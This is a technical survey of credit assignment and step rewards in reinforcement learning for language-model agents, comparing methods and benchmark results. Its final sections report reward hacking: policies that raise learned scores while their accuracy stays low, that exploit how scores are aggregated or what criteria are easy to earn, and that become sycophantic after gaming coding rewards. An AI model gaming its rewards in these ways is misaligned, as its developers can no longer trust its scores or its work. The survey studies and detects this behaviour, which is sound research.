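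For agents, a turn may be a more natural unit of credit than a token. Ren and colleagues examined a critic's predictions over 2,048 trajectories from one search agent's training run. In the median trajectory, differences between turns accounted for 89.5% of the variation in the predictions. Their method calculates credit for each turn from the predictions at its boundaries, then adjusts the credit of individual tokens without changing the turn's average.

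### Attention weights and new rollouts

A reward model's attention weights can also serve as shares of the score. A paper by He and colleagues describes a method called ABC, which multiplies a response's score by each token's share of the attention. If fetching the key had 60% of the attention in a successful attempt, it would get 60% of the score. But the shares are never negative, so every step's credit has the same sign as the total. If a failed attempt scored −1 with the same attention weights, fetching the key would get most of the negative credit.

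A learner can also return to an intermediate state and try again from there. VinePPO, by Kazemnejad and colleagues, replaces PPO's critic with these new attempts, called rollouts. If 2 of 10 rollouts succeed from just before the agent fetches the key, and 9 of 10 succeed from just after, fetching it gets a score of 0.7, the difference between the two success rates.

Rollouts measure success directly, but small samples give imprecise estimates. With 10 rollouts and a true success rate of 50%, the estimate has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Running 10 rollouts from every step of a 20-step attempt would require 200 partial attempts. Resuming from partway through a text is easy, but an agent that has sent an email or bought a product can't go back unless the environment can restore its earlier state.

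### Advantages and action values as step rewards

Rollouts and critics estimate how well a policy is likely to do, and developers can turn these estimates into step rewards in more than one way. Jia and colleagues prove that one way is sound and another can fail. As in the regret account of human preferences, an action's advantage is its Q-value minus the value of the state. But here both values assume that the agent otherwise follows some policy μ, which need not be the best one:

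A^μ(s, a) = Q^μ(s, a) − V^μ(s)

They prove that the advantages of any policy, good or bad, are valid step rewards. If the agent follows a policy π, the expected total of its advantages is

expected total of A^μ = J(π) − J(μ)

where J is a policy's true expected return. Each advantage measures the gain from replacing μ's choice at one step, and these gains add up to the whole difference between the two policies. Since J(μ) is the same whichever π the agent follows, the advantages rank all policies in the same order as the true reward.

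Q-values don't have this property. In Jia and colleagues' counterexample, an agent chooses between two rooms, B and C, and then takes one action in that room. Choosing a room earns no reward. In B, the good action earns 1 and the bad one earns 0, while in C they earn 2/3 and 1/2. The policy μ goes to B but takes the bad action in either room.

| Route | True return | Total of Q-values | Total of advantages |
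|---|---|---|---|
| B, good action | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, bad action | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C, good action | 2/3 | 7/6 | 2/3 |
| C, bad action | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

A policy trained to maximise the sum of Q-values would go to C and earn 2/3 instead of 1. Choosing C has a Q-value of 1/2 because μ would earn 1/2 there, and the action taken in C then adds its reward again. The advantages avoid this double counting, and their totals match the true returns in this example because μ earns 0.

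The same mistake can occur in the key task. If the step rewards were the predictions, an agent that fetched the key and then waited for five steps could receive 0.9 for each step it waited. If the rewards were the differences between successive predictions, it would receive nothing for waiting. These differences are the actions' advantages if the predictions are one policy's true success rates and each action has a predictable effect.

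The theorem applies to the total over a trajectory, not to each action. In the two-room example, choosing C first has an advantage of 1/2 and choosing B first has an advantage of 0, because μ would waste the opportunity in B. A policy that considered only the next reward would therefore still choose the wrong room. The guarantee weakens as the estimates become less accurate, the task gets longer, or coverage gets worse. Knox and colleagues found that in tasks that can end early, errors in the advantages can reward an agent for going in circles.

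### The argument for scoring only whole responses

He and colleagues argue that developers can train language models on whole-response scores without working out a reward for each token. They prove that the average training update is the same as it would be if the true token rewards were known. The proof separates the rewards that come before a token from those that come after it:

1. Earlier rewards can't depend on the token. Including them in its credit adds the same amount whichever token the model picks. The probabilities of all the options have to add up to 1, so a bonus that every option shares has no effect on average.
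2. Later rewards do depend on the token, so they belong in its credit. They vary with the rest of the response, but over many responses they average out to the token's true long-term value.

The theorem assumes that a response's score is the sum of its token rewards. This is a weak assumption, because each token's reward may depend on all the text before it, and the last token's reward can be the whole score. However, the theorem guarantees the right update only for the score the developer uses, even if that score rewards flawed reasoning.

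A more serious limitation is that the theorem concerns averages and does not bound the noise around them. He and colleagues acknowledge that a single sampled response leaves a clear margin of error. In the 20-step example, the comparison at step 7 is also correct on average, but making it precise takes about 1,900 attempts.

They also treat GRPO's division by the standard deviation as roughly a change in update size. But the divisor differs between tasks, so the division also changes how much each task counts in training. With four attempts, the divisor is 0.43 if one succeeds and 0.5 if two do.

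He and colleagues also propose TRePO, which assigns credit within a response. It samples new continuations at selected points and credits tokens with the change in the average score. They expect TRePO and PPO to have an advantage over GRPO if developers can train them efficiently, but they left tests of TRePO to later work. Their argument supports collecting labels only for whole responses, but it doesn't show that every token should get the same credit.

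### Four methods for AI agents

Four recent methods assign credit to parts of a trajectory without human labels for each step. Three need only the outcome of each attempt, while the fourth also uses information about the correct answer.

*SALT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with the advantages from GRPO or a similar method. It then looks for steps that several attempts share, with the same recent history, action and result. Each shared step gets the average of its advantages across those attempts, and the other steps keep their original advantages. If the three attempts in the earlier example fetched the key in the same way, that step would get (1.73 − 0.58 − 0.58) / 3, or 0.19, in each of them.

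AdaStep builds on GiGPO, which adds a second advantage to the one GRPO computes. GiGPO finds attempts that passed through the same state and compares the scores they earned afterwards, with success counting for less the later it comes. This comparison can be misleading when the scores differ because of later actions. In one shopping task from Wang and colleagues, two successful agents correctly selected the "three meat" flavour on the same page. One finished in 8 steps, while the other browsed further and took 23. GiGPO gave the same click an advantage of 3.33 in the first attempt and −1.51 in the second, while AdaStep gave it 1.07 and 0.35.

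AdaStep multiplies GiGPO's second advantage by a weight for each state:

w = variance between actions / (variance between actions + variance within actions)

The variance between actions measures how much their average results differ, while the variance within actions measures how much results differ after the same action. Suppose an agent chooses equally often between two actions, one that succeeds 80% of the time and one that succeeds 40% of the time. The variance between them is 0.04 and the average variance within them is 0.20, so the weight is 0.04 / 0.24, or about 0.17. If one action always succeeded and the other always failed, the weight would be 1.

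In *Beyond Trajectory Rewards*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) train search agents with Step Advantage Policy Optimization (SAPO). For each training question, they build a graph that links relevant people, places and things to the known answer. A step earns a reward of 2^(−d) for each new item it finds or cites, where d is the number of links between the item and the answer. If the question asks where the director of *Inception* was born, finding Christopher Nolan earns more than finding "science fiction".

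SAPO rescales these step scores to between −1 and 1 and combines them with the attempt's overall advantage:

step advantage = overall advantage + 0.5 × |overall advantage| × step score

If the overall advantage is −1, a step's advantage lies between −1.5 and −0.5. A useful search in a failed attempt therefore gets a smaller penalty, but never a positive advantage.

*AttnSR* (2026) adds step rewards to PPO based on the policy's own attention. It starts at the final step and traces back which earlier steps the model attended to, directly or through other steps. It then divides a small extra reward among them. This reward is positive if the attempt scored above a running average and negative if it scored below. Its size depends on how strong, focused and consistent the attention is, and its total stays between -0.25 and 0.25. As with ABC, all the steps in an attempt get extra rewards of the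 same sign. Attention shows which earlier steps the model drew on, but not whether they caused the success.

### Results on agent benchmarks

Researchers tested these methods on several kinds of task. ALFWorld has household tasks described in text, WebShop simulates an online shop, and ScienceWorld covers simple scientific procedures. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, and BrowseComp asks questions that require long web searches. The table shows success rates with and without each method, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

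| Method | Task | Model size | Baseline | Baseline result | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT | ALFWorld | 7 | GRPO | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| SALT | WebShop | 7 | GRPO | 72.4% | 76.2% |
| SALT | AppWorld, standard test | 32 | GRPO | 61.5% | 66.2% |
| AdaStep | ALFWorld, familiar settings | 7 | GiGPO | 92.7% | 97.7% |
| AdaStep | WebShop | 7 | GiGPO | 77.6% | 82.4% |
| AdaStep | ScienceWorld | 1.7 | GiGPO | 20.6% | 29.9% |
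| SAPO | BrowseComp | 8 | GRPO | 4.3% | 4.9% |
| SAPO | BrowseComp | 30 | GRPO | 14.9% | 42.8% |
| AttnSR | ALFWorld | 7 | PPO | 91.2% | 97.1% |
| AttnSR | WebShop | 7 | PPO | 40.2% | 41.0% |

Each method has to be judged against its own baseline because baseline results vary widely between papers. PPO with the same 7-billion-parameter model succeeded on about 43% of ALFWorld tasks in Wang and colleagues' experiments, 85.5% in Li and colleagues' and 91.2% in *AttnSR*. These differences are much larger than most of the gains from assigning credit more finely. In Li and colleagues' comparison, PPO also beat GRPO with SALT at this model size, by 85.5% to 77.8%.

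AdaStep's improvement is the most consistent. It scored higher than GiGPO with all three models on every benchmark, by 0.54 to 9.36 points. SALT's gain on AppWorld's harder test is less clear. In their text, Li and colleagues report an improvement over GRPO from 30.1% to 36.8%, but their table lists GRPO at 36.3%, which would leave a gain of only half a point.

SAPO produced the largest single improvement, but unlike GRPO, it used graphs showing how the facts behind each training question connect to the answer. The gain therefore can't be credited to a better division of the same score. The improvement was also much smaller with the 8-billion-parameter model. On GAIA, a set of 103 general research questions, that model's gain over GRPO amounted to one more correct answer.

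After correction for testing three benchmarks, AttnSR's improvement was statistically significant only on ALFWorld, where failures fell from 24 to 8 out of 274 tasks. The comparison used one training run per method, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary between runs. TARL, which has a language model judge each turn, solved 265 of the same tasks, one fewer than AttnSR.

### When finer credit helps and when it adds noise

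Finer-grained credit is most useful when attempts contain many decisions and the method can identify which of them affected the result. Experiments with AttnSR partly support this. AttnSR had no clear benefit on WebShop, where PPO's attempts averaged 6 steps, but a clear one on ALFWorld, where they averaged 19. Length doesn't fully explain the difference, though, because ScienceWorld's attempts averaged 31 steps and the success rate rose only from 28.6% to 30.9%.

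Adding more step rewards alone isn't enough. *AttnSR* includes a control that also spreads extra reward over the steps but gives more to later steps, regardless of their content. The control raised ALFWorld success from 91.2% to 92.3%, less than a fifth of AttnSR's gain. It also removed the adjustment for how reliable the attention was, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of attention.

Methods that compare attempts need enough matching steps, and the matches have to be genuine. Li and colleagues varied how much recent history two steps had to share before SALT merged them. With only one step of history, SALT did worse than plain GRPO because it merged steps that merely looked alike. Two or three steps worked well. With five, few steps matched and the benefit nearly disappeared. When each group had only four attempts, SALT also did slightly worse than GRPO, probably because there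 were too few different attempts to compare.

Faulty outside information can also do harm. Liu and colleagues damaged SAPO's graphs and tested the 8-billion-parameter agent on BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese version of BrowseComp. The agent scored 22.2% with intact graphs, but when they deleted 30% of the graphs' items, its score fell to 17.9%, below GRPO's 19.7%. SAPO also can't be used for open-ended tasks, because each graph must end in a known answer.

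In Wang and colleagues' tests with fixed weights, a moderate amount of GiGPO's step credit improved results, but too much made them worse. AdaStep, which adjusts the weight, did better than any of the fixed weights. However, it can estimate the weight only when it has at least two different actions in the same state and at least two results for each. Without these, the step credit's reliability was unknown, but giving it full weight still worked better on WebShop than ignoring it, with a success rate of 82.4% compared with 80.1%.

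## Interpreting a trajectory score and finding its errors

When a policy earns high scores for poor work, its developer needs to know which part of the trajectory the reward model scored wrongly. A per-step sum seems to show this directly, because the total divides exactly into one contribution per step. If the thermostat's trajectory scores −1.5, for example, one reading contributed −1, another −0.5 and the last 0.

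### Different step rewards with the same total

The division is exact, but it may not be the only one that fits the labels. Suppose the state in the key task shows whether the agent has the key and whether time has run out, and an attempt ends when the agent reaches the treasure with the key. Two reward models could then score the same events like this:

| Event | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
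| Fetching the key | 0 | 0.7 |
| Reaching the treasure with the key | 1 | 0.3 |
| Running out of time with the key | 0 | −0.7 |

Both models give a successful attempt a total of 1. They give a total of 0 to an attempt that never fetches the key and to one that fetches it but then runs out of time. Labels on whole trajectories therefore can't distinguish the models, even though A gives fetching the key no credit and B gives it most of the credit.

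*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that this ambiguity can remain even with unlimited data. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang and colleagues) explains that if people see everything and choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, the frequency of their choices determines the difference in return between any two trajectories. These differences are enough to identify the best policy, but not necessarily the reward for each step.

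The ambiguity is therefore often harmless in training, but it matters when a developer reads the step rewards as an explanation. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a developer who only wants the best policy can use any reward that makes the same policies optimal as the true reward does. Models A and B both meet that condition.

Knox and colleagues prove that preference labels can fail to identify the best policy even when people always choose the segment with the higher summed reward. Such choices show that a summed reward of 11 is better than 5 and 5 is better than 0, but not by how much, so they don't determine whether a certain 5 is better than an even chance of 11 or 0.

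### Dividing a single score

A model that gives the whole trajectory one score doesn't divide that score among the steps. In the two-step key task, going to the key zone and then the treasure zone scores 1, and every other trajectory scores 0. Replacing the first move with a move to the treasure zone lowers the score by 1, and so does replacing the second with a move to the key zone. If each drop is counted as that move's contribution, the contributions add up to 2, twice the score they are supposed to explain. Splitting the point equally would make them add up to 1, but the equal split is a convention and not something the model learned.

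Plots of a small memory and learned importance weights partly show how such models work. A more common approach is to score a trajectory's prefixes and see where the score changes.

### Scores for unfinished trajectories

Most reward models for text can output a score after any token, but training usually uses only the score after the last one. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a model trained this way with the Bradley-Terry formula may give arbitrary scores to partial responses. The final-memory model of Early and colleagues has the same weakness.

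Interconnects' *Why reward models are key for alignment*, a newsletter article from early 2024, shows what this looks like in practice. It runs a publicly available reward model on a growing sentence:

| Text so far | Score |
|---|---|
| I | 1.344 |
| I love | 1.152 |
| I love to | 2.174 |
| I love to walk | −0.385 |
| I love to walk the | 0.176 |
| I love to walk the dog | 2.305 |
| I love to walk the dog, | 1.619 |
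| I love to walk the dog, what | −0.201 |
| I love to walk the dog, what do | 1.255 |
| I love to walk the dog, what do you | 2.377 |
| I love to walk the dog, what do you like | 1.179 |
| I love to walk the dog, what do you like? | 1.298 |

If these scores were read as contributions, "walk" would have lowered the score by 2.6 points and "dog" would have raised it by 2.1. The highest-scoring text is a fragment that stops in the middle of a question. According to the article, developers commonly give truncated responses much less weight in PPO training because their rewards vary so much.

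Fixing this requires deciding what a prefix score should mean. *A Critical Look* trains on partial responses and gives each one the label of the full response. A prefix of the preferred response then counts as preferred even if it ends just after that response's only mistake. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) instead gives a prefix the score of its best possible completion. Other methods use the average score of its likely completions.

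The last two definitions can give very different numbers. Suppose an agent has fetched the key, and 2 in 10 of its likely continuations reach the treasure. The completions average 0.2, and the best scores 1. The best completion also scored 1 before the agent fetched the key, provided there was enough time, so scoring by the best completion gives no credit for fetching it. That score changes only when success becomes impossible, which makes it better suited to finding irreversible mistakes than to measuring progress.

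### Training every token to predict the final score

Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM) uses the average. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, adds two penalties to the Bradley-Terry loss. If s_k is the score after token k and K is the last token, the loss for a pair of responses is

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + 0.1 × Σ (s_k − s\*_{k+1})² + 0.01 × Σ (s_k − s\*_K)²

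with both sums covering every token before the last in each response. The asterisks mark targets that training treats as fixed, so each penalty moves the earlier score towards the later one and not the reverse.

The last term trains each prefix score to predict the final score. Squared error is smallest at the average, so if the same prefix leads to final scores of 0, 0 and 3, the best prediction is 1. The middle term trains each score to predict the next one, which leads to the same average when applied backwards from the end. These are also the two standard ways to train a critic, so the reward model learns to predict the average final score from each prefix, as a critic does.

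Nikulkov trained models on about 72,000 pairs of responses and tested them on the rest of the dataset. "Half" accuracy is how often the model picked the better response after reading only the first half of each. The table compares TCRM with an ordinary reward model and with ImplicitPRM, which also uses only outcome labels but calculates scores from the token probabilities of two language models.

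| Base model | Ordinary, full / half | ImplicitPRM, full / half | TCRM, full / half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% / 48.0% | 78.2% / 73.6% | 84.2% / 63.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% / 52.0% | 83.0% / 77.8% | 90.4% / 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% / 51.1% | 84.4% / 79.8% | 92.5% / 84.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% / 60.1% | 82.6% / 78.3% | 93.6% / 88.9% |

The ordinary models' accuracy on half-responses was close to chance. TCRM improved it substantially in most cases without losing accuracy on full responses, although with the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model it rose only from 52.3% to 57.6%. The penalty weights need to be chosen carefully. With only the final-score penalty, raising its weight from 0.01 to 1 cut full-response accuracy from 92.7% to 72.8%.

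In Nikulkov's tables, full-response accuracy with the final-score penalty was higher without fixed targets at six of the seven weights tested, which contradicts the paper's claim that fixing the targets protects it.

A developer might use TCRM's scores to find where a response goes wrong. In one example, a response to a request for the first ten Fibonacci numbers gave 10 instead of 8. TCRM's score fell sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered as correct numbers followed, while the ordinary model's score fluctuated throughout.

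A larger test used ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a maths solution. A version of TCRM trained on maths outcomes averaged an F1 score of 44.9, compared with 43.2 for the best version of ImplicitPRM and 24.7 for ABC, which splits up the final score according to attention. A 7-billion-parameter process reward model trained on step labels reached 73.5. Predicting the outcome well therefore recovers some information about errors, but much less than good step labels provide.

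TCRM also saves computing power in PPO, because one frozen model can supply both the reward and the critic's predictions. This cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, while scores from a separate reward model remained comparable.

Prefix scores only approximate the average final score over possible completions. Nikulkov found that when a prefix score was high, the final score tended to be even higher, so the model wasn't using all the information in the prefix. The average also depends on which policy completes the trajectory. A strong policy may often recover from a prefix that a weak one can't, so the right score for a prefix changes during training.

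A drop in the score also shows when evidence of a problem appeared, which may be later than the mistake. If a coding agent breaks a program at step 5 and first runs the tests at step 20, a predictor that didn't detect the faulty edit will lower its score at step 20, even though running the tests was the right thing to do.

### Scores that rise with length

*Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces Contextual Early Reward (CER), a method for scoring the unfinished work of coding agents. A language model writes a rubric for the task and stage, using lessons from earlier tasks and differences between the current attempts. A judge then scores each attempt on the same criteria, and the weighted average of those scores is the attempt's overall score.

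CER works well for choosing between attempts that have run for the same number of steps. In a test on SWE-bench Verified, it guided a search with eight continuations per round, and the agent then finished the chosen attempt. With a 60-step budget, the Nemotron 3 Ultra model solved 67.6% of problems, compared with 63.4% for the best method that judged eight completed attempts and 58.6% for a random choice among them.

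The same scores fail when the attempts have different lengths. Yao and colleagues took one attempt at each of the 500 problems and scored it every 10 steps, with the same retrieved lessons each time:

| Measure | Step 10 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.431 | 0.852 |
| Cross-entropy against the final result | 0.755 | 3.514 |

The attempts and their final results were the same in both columns, so the judge became more confident without becoming more accurate. Giving every attempt a 50% chance would produce a cross-entropy of 0.693, and the judge's scores were worse than that even at step 10. At step 100, the judge typically gave the actual result a probability of about 3%.

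A bias that adds the same amount to every attempt at a given step doesn't affect their ranking. But if a developer used the change in score as a step reward, an agent would receive about 0.42 on average between steps 10 and 100 whether or not it was getting closer to a solution. Yao and colleagues conclude that CER is suitable for comparing attempts at a fixed length but not as a general process reward model.

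A trajectory can also be scored too early, before it contains much to judge. The median attempt by a separate model, Qwen 3.5 9B, began editing at step 22 and testing its edits at step 28. In one of the three data splits, policies trained on CER scores from the first 10, 20, 30 and 40 steps solved 48.1%, 48.3%, 49.8% and 52.7% of test problems, respectively. Opening the right files was, by itself, a weak sign of success.

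### Predicting outcomes from other attempts at the task

Precog-RM, from Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, predicts success by comparing an attempt with labelled attempts at the same task. It works in four stages:

1. A fixed text encoder turns each action and each response from the environment into a vector.
2. A small transformer processes these vectors and averages the results into one vector for the attempt.
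3. The model averages the vectors of a few successful attempts to get a "pass" point, and does the same with failed attempts to get a "fail" point.
4. It converts the new attempt's distances from the two points into a probability:

P(success) = exp(−d_pass) / (exp(−d_pass) + exp(−d_fail))

An attempt at distance 1 from the pass point and 3 from the fail point gets a probability of passing of about 88%. One version is trained on randomly shortened attempts so that it can score prefixes, and it can withhold a prediction when its confidence is low.

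With a confidence threshold of 0.9, this version stopped 45% of attempts early on Tau2-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, and 84% of those predictions were right. On BFCLv3, which tests calls to software functions, it stopped 37% and was right about 90% of those. On AgentClinic, a simulated medical consultation, its predictions for prefixes were near chance. The evidence there often doesn't determine the result, because an agent can reach the diagnosis from its own medical knowledge. When Gill and colleagues removed the ability to order tests, they found no confirmed drop in success on 62% to 83% of scenarios, depending on the model. They excluded those scenarios from the evaluation, but prediction remained difficult.

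Precog-RM also stopped attempts during GRPO training, and each stopped attempt received its predicted result as a reward. One setting reduced computation by 47.3%, but the trained agent solved 31.9% of test tasks instead of 35.0%. With a more cautious setting, computation fell by 10.1% and the agent solved 35.6%.

Precog-RM's accuracy doesn't explain why an attempt succeeded. Its final design gives the transformer no information about the order of steps, and has a 0.906 chance of ranking a random success above a random failure. For a version that includes the order, the chance was 0.814. Shuffling the steps of each attempt lowered that only to 0.811, so even this version made almost no use of order. Such a model can score an attempt by what happened in it, but it can't distinguish fetching a key before visiting the treasure from fetching it afterwards, unless the environment's responses reveal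 the order.

### Probing the agent instead of the reward model

Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, look for signs of success in the internal activations of an agent's language model. They set each step's reward to the average final reward of several rollouts from that point. They label the step a success or a failure if its reward fits one group of reference steps and not the other, using a statistical method designed to limit each kind of labelling error to 10%. They then test whether a linear probe, a simple classifier, can predict the label from the activations.

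On familiar ScienceWorld tasks, the probes were right 83% to 100% of the time, depending on the step and the layer of the network. On ALFWorld, accuracy ranged from 60% to 95%. Every ALFWorld figure is a multiple of 5%, which suggests the test sets were very small.

A probe that predicts success shows that the activations contain information about it, but the agent may not use that information. To test whether it does, the researchers pushed the activations in the "success" direction at the third step of ScienceWorld tasks. This raised accuracy by 1.1%, while choosing the best of several attempts raised it by 2.8%. The small gain is preliminary evidence that the direction affects behaviour. The step rewards used for the labels could still be wrong, because a probe trained on faulty labels can learn to predict the faults.

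### Tests that change one thing at a time

A more direct way to find errors is to edit a trajectory and check whether its score changes as it should. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested five process reward models on 4,687 maths solutions, using edits that should not change the score, such as restating earlier steps or reordering steps without breaking the dependencies between them. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used both edits of this kind and edits that should lower the score, including pairing a solution with an unrelated question.

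| Change | Correct response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Restate earlier steps | No rise | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM raised its score by over 10% on 47.6% of solutions |
| Reorder steps, keeping dependencies | No change | Math-Shepherd raised its score by over 10% on 32.8% of solutions |
| Rephrase the text | No change | Skywork and Qwen scores usually moved by less than 0.1 |
| Swap the question | Large fall | Skywork's score typically fell by about 0.8, while Qwen's barely changed |

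No model passed every test, and good results on one didn't predict good results on another. Reordering also reduced the correlation between Math-Shepherd's scores and correctness by 0.152, from an already low 0.381.

Shihab and colleagues show exactly when restatements raise a score that is the mean of its step scores. If a solution has k steps with a mean of r, and someone adds m steps with a mean of q, the score changes by

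m / (k + m) × (q − r)

If four steps have a mean score of 0.70, adding two restatements that each score 0.95 raises the mean by 2/6 × 0.25, or about 0.08. Restatements are usually true, so a model that scores only correctness would probably score them highly.

Reordering the steps of a trajectory should change its score only if the order matters. Swapping two independent calculations should leave the score unchanged, but visiting the treasure before fetching the key should change it. *CRoS* (2026) tests a language model's reasoning by shuffling the lines without rewording them and measuring how much the probability of the original answer drops under a fixed model. A large drop suggests that the answer depends on the argument as written. A developer could test a reward model in a similar way by comparing how its scores change under harmless and harmful reorderings.

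The change in score after deleting a step is harder to interpret. If the record no longer shows the agent fetching the key but still shows it using the key, the score may fall because the record is inconsistent. Deletion also measures what the reward model relied on, not how the step affected the result. Returning to the state before the step and trying another action, where the environment allows it, measures that effect more clearly.

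To check for length bias, developers can compare successful and failed attempts of the same length, or score the same attempts at several points, as Yao and colleagues did. They can also add steps that don't affect the result, such as reopening a file, and check that the score doesn't rise.

The most informative edit to an agent's trajectory may be to change only the environment's state. In the shopping task, a developer could keep every message and action but replace the shop's empty order records with a completed order. The outcome score should then change from failure to success. If it doesn't, the verifier is scoring the agent's account instead of the result. Tiwari and colleagues' question swap similarly keeps the agent's text and changes the facts that determine whether the text is right.

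### How policies exploit learned scores

Edits test for weaknesses that someone has thought of, but a policy can find others during training. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on AIME competition problems, using only a process reward model's scores as the reward. The language model's reward rose above 0.9 while its accuracy stayed below 4%. They attribute about 43% of the increase in reward to changes in style.

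What the policy learned depended on the reward model. With Skywork, the researchers scored each solution by its last step, and the policy wrote elaborate but faulty reasoning. With Qwen, they used the lowest step score, and the policy avoided mistakes by writing very little and leaving out the substance. This fits the use of a minimum, since every extra step is another chance of a low score. The problems were probably too hard for such a small model, so the reward doesn't fully explain its low accuracy. But a sound reward would not have risen above 0.9 for those answers.

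Scores for whole attempts can fail in a similar way. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose reward added up points for correctness, searching, citations and format. By step 1,000 of training, the reward had risen to about 0.50, but the share of new questions it answered exactly right had fallen to 19.9%, from 26.8% at step 500. The points for searching, citations and format were easier to earn and didn't require a correct answer.

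CER had a better result. Yao and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 9B on rubric scores for the first 40 steps, with no test results during training. The share of problems solved rose from 44.5% to 51.6%, compared with 49.7% for training on complete attempts and their test results. The fixed cutoff prevented the agent from benefiting from the length bias. They also checked for two signs of exploitation and found that the agent didn't submit its work early more often than the comparison agent and rarely claimed success without running anything. But for pairs of attempts with different test results, the rubric scores agreed with the tests only 60.9% of the time, so the agent could have exploited the scores in ways these checks would miss.

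These experiments don't establish whether step scores are exploited less than trajectory scores. The most extreme failure involved step scores, but the policies, tasks and reward models all differed, and nobody trained the same policy on both kinds of score with equally good labels. How a score combines its parts seems to matter at least as much as whether it rates steps or whole trajectories. The mean can reward restatement, the minimum can reward saying little, and a sum of criteria can reward meeting the easy ones.

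Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, search for such weaknesses. They train one policy to exploit a fixed reward model and a second model to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal activations. A policy trained to game coding rewards also became more sycophantic, although it received no direct reward for that. A detector trained in one area also helped to suppress exploits in others.
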